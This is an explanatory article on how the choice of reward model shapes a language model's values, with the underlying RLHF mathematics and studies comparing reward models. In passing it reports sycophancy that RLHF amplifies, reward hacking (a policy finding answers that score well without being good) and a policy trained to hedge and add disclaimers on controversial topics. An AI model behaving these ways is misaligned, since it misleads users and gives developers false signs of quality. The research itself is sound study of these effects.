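# How the choice of reward model changes the values of a language model

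## How a reward model shapes a language model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, higher for better answers. Developers use reward models late in the training of a language model, when it can already write fluently, to make it answer the way they want. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats until the language model mostly writes answers that score well.

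Public benchmarks such as RewardBench help people choose a reward model. They report accuracy, the share of test items on which a reward model gives its highest score to the answer labelled better. But two reward models with the same accuracy can still differ on matters that make up little or none of the test, such as whether to go along with a user's mistake, how long an answer should be, when to refuse, and which side of a political question to favour. Language models trained on the two may then develop different habits. The size of the difference varies a lot, and in some experiments it is close to zero. The mechanism is much the same each time, though, and one formula describes most of it.

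### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing power. A network that starts with random settings reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the methods used after pretraining, that pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The resulting model has broad knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

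Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a language model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the model to predict the tokens of those answers. SFT gives the model examples to copy, but no worse answers for contrast.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. A person or an AI judge looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to a large set of such choices and then train the language model to score well on it. Researchers call the language model at this stage a "policy", meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt. Preference training moves probability from some answers to others. "Base model" here means the already trained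 language model from which a policy or a reward model starts.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of a next token. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method, which is to take a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and add one layer on top that outputs this number. The training data are prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer. The labels can come from people, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists automated sources, such as known correct answers and the judgements of other language models.

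To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen by the rater. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. The training loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

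This formula uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best policy under the usual training objective unchanged. So if one reward model gives an answer a 7 and another gives it a 3, that doesn't show that the first model favors the answer more. We can instead compare the models' reward gaps for a trait, meaning the average score of answers that have the trait minus the average score of answers that lack it.

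The reward gap between two answers reflects how often raters prefer one to the other. If 73% of them prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one, the Bradley-Terry fit scores the flattering answer about one point higher, because the natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, is about one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works this out for agreement with a user's false belief. With unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to match the raters exactly, the gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the raters' log-odds of preferring agreement, averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind. Pairs of two agreeing answers or two corrections cannot create this gap, so it may depend on only a few of the hundreds of thousands of comparisons in a preference dataset.

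Counting wins can mislead because the average is over log-odds. If raters slightly prefer the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs but overwhelmingly reject it in a few, the average can still be negative.

### Where developers use the scores

The standard way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. PPO makes that answer more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) removes the need for the value model. It draws a group of answers to the same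 prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. NVIDIA drew 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step when training the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy on its scores. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. The developer can also use this method to produce training data, by sampling many answers, keeping those that score well, and running SFT on them. Wang and colleagues describe this for problems with a known solution, where the filter keeps only correct answers. On open-ended prompts, a reward model can filter the answers.

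A reward model can shape a language model even when the language model is trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers. It needs no separate reward model because the policy's own probabilities, compared with those of its starting point, serve as the reward. But the pairs still need labels. Many developers sample answers from the current policy and use a reward model to decide which is the chosen one, so the policy learns the reward model's preferences from the labels.

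### What choosing a reward model covers

The simplest way to get a reward model is to download one. Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models, some already public and some of their own making. Among those near the top of their ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B starts from a Llama model by Meta and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B from a Gemma model by Google, as their names indicate. A developer who trains a reward model instead has to pick both the base model and the comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a framework called HelpSteer3 to turn a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba into a reward model. NVIDIA then adjusted the scores for length and added a bonus for concise answers that pass a quality bar. An American company's language model thus learned part of how it responds from a reward model with a Chinese base model and scores adjusted to favour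 brevity, and the reward model's accuracy would reveal neither fact.

Few developers now train on a single reward, so they also have to choose how much weight each one gets. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a model to predict how a computer environment responds to an AI agent. The reward gave an AI judge's scores nine times the weight of a strict right-or-wrong check. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, divides the aims for general conversation into basic correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on particular tasks. For emotional intelligence, Zhipu wanted answers that are empathetic and close to natural human communication. It had to make this decision about the model's character before it could build anything to score the answers.

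By 2026, other methods have also replaced the scalar reward model, the Bradley-Terry kind that gives one number and no explanation, in many of its uses. Some of those uses now rely on checkable rewards, where a program runs the code or compares the result with a known answer. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, used only checkable rewards in the reinforcement learning stage of the coding model described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Every prompt allowed an unambiguous check, so JetBrains did not have to train a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal.

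For tasks without a checkable answer, many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of the answers before scoring them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA says it uses one because such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models, which lowers the risk of reward hacking, where the policy finds answers that score well without being good. Zhipu found scalar models efficient and stable but easier to exploit than generative ones, which were noisier. It kept both, along with rules. StepFun, another Chinese developer, uses checkers for logic and code in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). For tasks without a checkable answer, it uses a generative model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer.

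These judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the reward as a sum of the judge's scores on each criterion, weighted by the developer. The criteria can be written separately for each prompt, or they can be general principles that apply to every prompt, usually called a constitution. A rubric makes some of the values explicit, which a scalar model never does, but others still depend on how the judge decides whether an answer is "clear" or "respectful". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge for this reason.

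*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models. The company uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and rubrics and a generative reward model for the rest. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, learning to judge and to answer at the same time from a small set of human annotations. This design has no separate reward model to choose, so DeepSeek instead chooses the rubrics, the annotations and the model it starts from.

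RLHF is still in use, however. NVIDIA kept an RLHF stage for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, in which the generative reward model compares every pair of answers the policy writes to a prompt. But Lightning, the smaller of the two models in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), goes through only SFT and training with checkable rewards. The developers named here publish their recipes, so they may not be typical of companies that don't.

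The differences between these systems matter less than one might expect for the argument that follows, because a Bradley-Terry model, a judge with a rubric and a test suite all assign a number to an answer, and the mathematics uses only that number. They differ in how much the number can depend on taste. A test suite that measures correctness cannot reward flattery, and if a test suite did reward it, Shapira and colleagues would call that a mistake in its specification. A reward model that favours flattery, however, may accurately reflect its raters' preferences.

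### From scores to probabilities

If training did nothing except raise the score, the policy would drift toward whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting point. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, the training objective is

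maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting policy)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly training pushes the policy toward higher reward. The larger β is, the weaker the penalty, and the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase its reward. This follows the convention of Shapira and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty, so their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

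The objective has an exact solution. Write p₀(y) for the probability of answer y before training and p₁(y) for its probability afterwards:

p₁(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β × r) under the starting policy, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Shapira and colleagues show that p₁ maximizes the objective by rewriting it as a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between the policy and p₁. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals p₁.

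Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the reward model can only raise the probability of answers that the starting policy already produces occasionally.

From here it is a short step to behaviour in general. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, say agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it does not. The average of g is then the rate of that behaviour. (The result also holds when g is a measure such as length, as long as it has some upper limit.) The new average of g is the old average of g × exp(β × r), divided by Z. Subtract the old average of g, and what remains is Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

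new average of g − old average of g = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the starting policy. It is positive when answers with more of g tend to have a higher exp(β × r), and negative when they tend to have a lower one. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it is associated with higher exp(β × r) among the answers the policy already gives, whether or not anybody meant to reward it. Agreement, for example, can become more common because raters like it for its own sake, or because agreeing answers happen to be warmer and better organised.

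The simplest case has just two possible answers, one that agrees and one that corrects. Each new probability is the old one times exp(β × its score), over Z. Divide one by the other and Z cancels:

new odds of agreement = old odds × exp(β × gap)

where the gap is the score for agreement minus the score for correction. Several rewards combine just as simply. If the developer adds them up with weights, the gap is the weighted sum of the separate gaps, and changing the weights can reverse its sign.

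### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose a policy agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Reward model A scores agreement one point higher than correction, and reward model B scores it one point lower. With β set to 1, training on A multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, which raises them to 1.16, or a probability of 54%. Training on B divides the odds by e, which lowers them to 0.16, or a probability of 14%.

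Now suppose the developer had compared A and B beforehand on a benchmark of 100 pairs, of which only four set agreement against correction.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 96 other pairs | 90 | 86 |
| Right on the 4 agreement pairs | 0 | 4 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Score gap in favour of agreement | +1 | −1 |
| Agreement before training | 30% | 30% |
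| Agreement after training | 54% | 14% |

The two reward models tie on the benchmark, but the resulting policies are 40 percentage points apart. Without the four agreement pairs, A would have won by 94% to 90%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap. Suppose a reward model C gets the same pairs right and wrong as A but puts agreement three points ahead. C would have the same accuracy as A, but a policy trained on it would agree about 90% of the time. If a developer noticed the problem and averaged the scores of A and B, the gap would be zero and a policy trained on the average would stay at 30%.

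The effect of training also depends on the policy's starting point. A policy that agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time ends up at under 3% after training on A. The odds still grow by a factor of 2.72, but agreement was so unlikely to begin with that it remains rare. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, since the reward gap has little effect on such a model. The same reward model can therefore look harmful to one team and harmless to another if they start from different policies.

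Real policies can agree or correct in thousands of ways, with different scores, so the gap between average scores is no longer enough to predict the effect of training. The odds of agreement are multiplied by the average of exp(β × r) among agreeing answers divided by the same average among corrections. At small β, this factor depends mainly on the difference in average scores. At larger β, a few extreme scores can dominate it, as Shapira and colleagues show with a construction. For example, if every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5, agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.25. With β at 0.1, the policy's rate of agreement rises from 30% to 31%. With β at 1, it falls from 30% to 12% because training makes the rare high-scoring corrections much more common.

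The exact solution assumes that the optimisation runs to its end and that the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. An actual PPO or GRPO run stops earlier, and a change learned on one prompt affects others. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so doubling every score leaves the reward part of its update unchanged, whereas in the formula it would have the same effect as halving β. The formula is therefore a good guide to which way a behaviour will move under moderate optimisation pressure, but a poorer guide to how far it will move.

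Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for how best-of-N changes the rate of a behaviour. They define an answer's rank as the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. The change equals N times the covariance between the behaviour and the (N − 1)th power of the rank. As N grows, only answers ranked near the very top matter, so a behaviour becomes more common if it is over-represented among them. Because the formula uses ranks rather than scores, the size of the score gap between answers has no effect. In the two-answer example with N = 4, reward model A selects an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four agrees, which happens 76% of the time. Reward model C prefers agreement more strongly than A but gives the same 76%. Reward model B selects an agreeing answer only when all four agree, which happens less than 1% of the time.

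### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can study what a reward model favours at different stages of this process, and some stages provide stronger evidence than others.

Score evidence concerns only the reward model. A researcher takes pairs of answers that differ in one trait, scores them with the reward model, and reports the gap. This doesn't require training a policy, so one team can cover dozens of reward models in a single study. In the example, the score evidence is A's gap of +1 and B's gap of −1. The gap shows whether the reward model would push a policy toward the trait or away from it, but not whether a given policy ever produces the trait. The researcher's test answers may also be quite unlike those a policy writes in training. If the answers in each pair also differ in tone or length, the gap reflects those differences too.

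Selection evidence comes from best-of-N sampling. The researcher draws answers from an actual policy, keeps the ones the reward model scores highest, and checks whether the trait has become more common. The result therefore reflects how often the policy showed the trait before selection. But best-of-N does not change the policy itself. In the example, the 76% figure applies to A and a particular policy at N = 4, while the figure for the trained policy was 54%.

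Training evidence comes from studying a policy after it has been trained with the reward model. It is the only direct evidence about the values of the finished language model, and the most expensive to get. The policies being compared must have the same starting point, prompts, β and number of training steps, and differ only in their reward models. Companies that change the reward model in a product usually change other things in the same release, which makes even a large shift in behaviour hard to attribute to the reward model.

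## What benchmark accuracy shows about a reward model, and what it misses

The two reward models in the worked example tied at 90% because they differed much only on agreement, which only four of the hundred test pairs concerned. Whether a real benchmark has the same weakness depends on what it tests. RewardBench 2 is useful to examine because Malik and colleagues, who built it, also used some of the reward models it ranks to train policies.

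### What RewardBench 2 tests

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of them come from real conversations between people and chatbots that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with four answers, only one of them right, so a reward model that scored the answers at random would have an accuracy of about 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
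|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It is accurate, while the other three contain errors, some of them planted |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It declines, wholly or partly, a request that the guidelines say to decline |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked and not a slightly different one |
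| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow |

In the Ties domain, a reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

Most of these domains concern matters of fact, because Malik and colleagues wanted answers that are right or wrong rather than labels based on people's preferences, which are subjective. For the safety domain, they drew on an existing dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. They dropped four of its categories, including subjective matters, because the field still disagrees about how a model should respond to them. Dropping these categories makes the benchmark fairer but removes some of the questions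 on which two developers' values are most likely to differ. Each safety item compares one answer that declines with three that comply, so a reward model that favoured refusal on every prompt would lose no points in this domain. No domain focuses on correcting a mistaken user or on political opinion.

Even on the traits the benchmark covers, models with the same average can score differently on individual traits. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a public reward model, and Claude Opus 4, which Malik and colleagues tested as a judge, both average 76.5, but Claude leads by almost nine points on factuality and INF-ORM by about seven on safety. Changing the training data can also raise the average while lowering the score on one trait. The team trained reward models from the same starting model on two sets of comparisons, one from the developer Skywork and one from the Allen Institute's Tulu project. The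 best Skywork-trained model had the higher average, 66.7 against 63.5, and scored seven points higher on safety but eleven points lower on factuality.

### Benchmark scores and the policies that result

To see whether a higher score leads to a better policy, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The prompts came from the Tulu preference data, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, which is a β of 20 in the notation used here. They measured each policy by its average score on nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data averaged 60.3.

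They also used the same 17 reward models for best-of-N, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the starting policy. The best-of-N column below averages over a different set of tasks, so its numbers can be compared with each other but not with those in the PPO column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO | Average with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on Tulu data or on both datasets | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
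| Tulu-based, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu-based, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

Very bad reward models produced bad policies, so a low benchmark score is a useful warning. But above a benchmark score of about 50, policy performance levelled off. Nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of each other, and the best of these policies came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. This may be partly because the team reports the best checkpoint from a range of training settings.

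The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores did worse than all nine. The top one, at 72.6, raised the policy's score by less than half a point. These three came from a different lineage, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both lineages start from the same pretrained Llama, which Meta and the Allen Institute each trained further in their own way. Reward models of the right lineage also did worse if their training data came only from Skywork, though the drop was smaller. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

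The benchmark predicts best-of-N performance much better than PPO performance. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-N scores, and the Llama-based models that did so badly in PPO performed best.

These experiments measured capability. The best-of-N tasks were GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (code), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (facts), IFEval (following instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (a judge's opinion of general answers). None of them tests refusals, flattery or political lean. For the PPO runs, Malik and colleagues give one average over nine tasks. The nine policies that finished within 1.2 points of each other are about equally capable on these tasks, but they could still differ in what they refuse, how readily they agree with a user, or their political lean.

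### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even if a benchmark covered every trait, accuracy would have a second limitation. It depends on the order of two scores, not the distance between them, as reward model C in the worked example showed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the distance can matter more than the order.

They assume there is a true reward, a score for what the developer really wants, and ask how long training on an imperfect reward model takes to raise the true reward by a fixed amount. The time depends on the reward variance, which can be estimated by drawing two answers to the same prompt from the policy, halving the squared difference between their reward model scores, and averaging over many draws. The variance is high if the reward model gives the policy's likely answers widely different scores, and close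 to zero if it gives them all nearly the same score, even if it ranks them perfectly.

Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers, one good, one middling and one bad. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0, so it ranks the bad answer above the middling one and has an accuracy of two in three. With β at 1, the formula from the previous section raises the probability of the good answer from 33.3% to 33.7% with the first reward model and to 67% with the second.

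Razin and colleagues study the speed of training rather than its end result, which the previous example illustrated. PPO and GRPO follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the average score fastest. If all the likely answers score about the same, moving probability from one to another hardly changes the average, so the gradient is tiny and training is slow. They prove that the time needed to raise the average score grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

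In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while one that ranks almost every pair wrong can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model succeeds because it scores one excellent answer far above all the others, and the order of the rest hardly matters. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, so they also tested the idea on real language models.

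In one experiment, researchers used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five others to imitate it with different mixes of data. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's own scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. They put all the scores on a common scale so that the variances could be compared. They then trained a language model, Pythia-2.8B, separately with each reward model. The sixth raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. These figures are rough because there were so few reward models, and the second is negative largely because of the artificial sixth model. But for the first couple of passes, training on one of the imitations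 raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

Accuracy still matters. In longer runs, the gains from the imitations levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors. An average of variance and accuracy predicted early progress best, with a correlation of 0.94. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters. This fits Malik's results, where the benchmark predicted best-of-N performance well and PPO performance poorly.

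Reward variance also depends on the policy, because it is measured on the answers the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on the first RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies. This may partly explain why lineage mattered so much in the PPO experiment.

The same reasoning applies to values, although the paper does not test this. By the covariance formula in the previous section, training changes a behaviour most when that behaviour is associated with large differences in score. Suppose a reward model always adds a little to an answer's score for accuracy and much more for length. If accuracy and length are unrelated in the policy's answers, training will make the answers longer well before it makes them more accurate. This reward model would still score 100%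 on a benchmark of factual questions with answers of equal length.

### Errors that help and errors that harm

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sort a reward model's errors by how they affect training. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes the policy toward an answer with a strength equal to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. A common answer can therefore gain more probability than a better but rare one.

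Shang and colleagues prove that some errors in a reward model can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training pushes an answer up by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That push is 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best one. Because the first push is more than 17 times as large, the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer is above average, and training moves straight towards it.

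Some reward model errors make little difference. If a wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, it usually doesn't become more likely, and if the policy almost never gives the answer, its score hardly matters. The harmful errors overrate bad answers. Giving a bad answer a very high score leads to reward hacking. A middling score can also do damage if the bad answer is common, because the policy may keep giving it instead of improving.

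The proofs assume a simple policy and a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues found the same stalling in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They asked it to meet two constraints in each answer. When one was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for meeting either constraint could lead it to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding it only when it met both could teach it both. This did not always happen, and giving half the reward sometimes worked better.

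They also used the theory to build a better accuracy measure, which discounts errors that are unlikely to do harm. To test it, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores varied widely. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The true reward was again ArmoRM's score, so these experiments test how well accuracy predicts progress towards one set of preferences, but not how the resulting policies differ in other ways.

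### Stereotypes and moral judgement

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, test whether reward models that score well on a benchmark also score well on social questions. They turned existing datasets on safety, morality, ethics and stereotypes into pairs of answers and scored them with 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were DPO-trained policies, whose own probabilities can serve as a reward. They studied five of the dedicated models closely, which scored from 83.2 to 95.0 on the first RewardBench. In three of the datasets, one answer in each pair is labelled as better, so accuracy can be measured on them.

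| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety | Moral norms | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | **92.2%** | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 87.9% | 88.0% | **75.1%** |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 84.0% | **95.1%** | 72.1% |

INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench score but was not the best in any of the three domains, and the lowest scorer of the five reward models was the best on moral norms.

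INF-ORM-70B's last place in ethics may be a poor measure of its ethical judgement. The ethics column combines five kinds of question, and most of the reward models scored close to chance on two of them, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn that the format caused these low scores. About half of the common-sense pairs joined two unrelated texts, and the prompt did not make clear what kind of answer was wanted. With properly matched pairs and a clearer instruction, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy on common-sense morality rose from 39% to almost 100%. A clearer prompt also raised its accuracy from 42% to 69% on the easier of two sets of utilitarian questions. These two subjects pulled down its ethics average, and it was the best of the five models on two of the others, duty and virtue.

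The researchers tested for stereotypes with StereoSet, which pairs a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same short context. Skywork-8B looks almost neutral overall, preferring the stereotype in 51% of pairs, because opposite tendencies nearly cancel out. It prefers the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, but the anti-stereotype in 57% of those about race and 60% of those about religion. All five models did worst on gender.

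The reward models showed a different pattern of gender bias on a second dataset, WinoGender, which compares their scores for sentences about someone's work that differ only in the pronouns. Skywork-8B preferred the male version in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B preferred the female version in 65%. ArmoRM, which served as the true reward in the Princeton experiments, had almost no preference here, although it had the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. These results also depend on wording. An explicit instruction to complete the sentence more than halved Skywork-8B's male preference, measured in log-odds.

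Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared their rankings with RewardBench scores, which had been published for 24 of the 27 models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The RewardBench score had a correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on the three labelled datasets. Its correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender. The gender figure is not statistically significant, and it mostly reflects the mix of models, because the DPO-trained policies were close to neutral on gender while the dedicated reward models tended to prefer the stereotype regardless of their RewardBench rank.

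The correlations between benchmark accuracy and avoiding stereotypes about race and religion come mostly from differences between families of base models, and they disappear within a family. The family therefore predicts whether a reward model avoids stereotypes better than the benchmark score does. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports inherited differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models.

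Ghazaryan and Dönmez trained no policy, so their evidence covers only reward model scores. But Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found that a gender bias in a reward model can reach the policy. They took comparisons between job recommendations and flipped a growing share of the labels towards the gender stereotype. They trained ordinary reward models on these comparisons, used the reward models to select answers, and fine-tuned language models on the selected answers. The more labels they flipped, the more often the language models recommended stereotypical jobs. The models' film recommendations also became more stereotyped, although the training had not involved films. The planted bias may be stronger than any in ordinary preference data, so the experiment shows that a reward model can pass on a gender bias, but not how much bias a typical one passes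 on.

### Policies trained on reward models of equal accuracy

A direct test would be to train the same initial policy separately on several reward models of about the same accuracy and compare how the resulting policies behave. Such an experiment exists for length and formatting, but no published study appears to have tested refusals, sycophancy or political lean this way.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google pretrained five copies of a small language model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the sample of text it is trained on. They trained reward models from each copy on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models of this size averaged 68.5% accuracy on comparisons of helpful answers, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Yet when two reward models from different copies each picked the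 best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

The team next ran PPO with one reward model from each copy. In the preference data, about 8% of answers contained a list, and raters had not favoured them. With three of the five reward models, the share rose to about 50% in the policy's answers. Eisenstein and colleagues give that figure only for those three, which suggests that the share was different with the other two. In a separate task, summarising Reddit posts, all five reward models made the policy's summaries much longer, and averaging their scores did not prevent it.

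Equally accurate reward models thus may or may not share a bias. But a change of random seed is about the smallest difference two reward models can have. Two public reward models usually differ in base model and training data too, so their preferences could diverge more. The reward models in this experiment were also small and much less accurate than today's.

The closest comparison for refusals is a case study in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), which describes in plain language what a policy has learned from its reward model. The case study compares policies trained on three reward models meant to capture general dialogue quality. The policy trained on a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model learned to refuse unethical requests and avoid sensitive ones. The policy trained on a 1-billion-parameter Skywork model became vaguer on controversial topics and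 added more disclaimers. The third policy mainly produced less explicit content. The paper suggests that the smaller base model explains the hedging, but one reward model of each size is not enough to establish that. The two Skywork models also probably differ in accuracy, since larger reward models tended to score higher in Malik's tests.

*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a much more tightly controlled design. Two GRPO runs use the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. They differ only in the reward model's final layer, which is edited in one run and left unchanged in the other. Claude Sonnet 5 then rates the answers for needless length, unsupported confidence and sycophancy. Applying this design to two reward models that tie on a benchmark would provide the missing test.

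Gaebler and colleagues come closest on political lean and sycophancy, although they did not match their rewards for accuracy. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, used 89 of them, and had a language model score answers on each. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores. For each setting of the weights, they selected the answer with the highest reward for every prompt and fine-tuned a language model on those answers. They kept the prompts, candidate answers and training procedure the same throughout.

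Putting more weight on conservative arguments and less on liberal ones made all three language models tested more conservative, including on topics left out of the training. The shift was comparable in size to the differences among existing commercial and open models. More weight on helpfulness made the models more willing to assist with harmful requests, and a penalty on sycophancy made their ratings of a text depend less on whether the user had said they liked it. Scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, stayed broadly stable across the settings. A developer who compared the models only on such tests would have seen little sign that their politics had changed.

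## Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained on the same data

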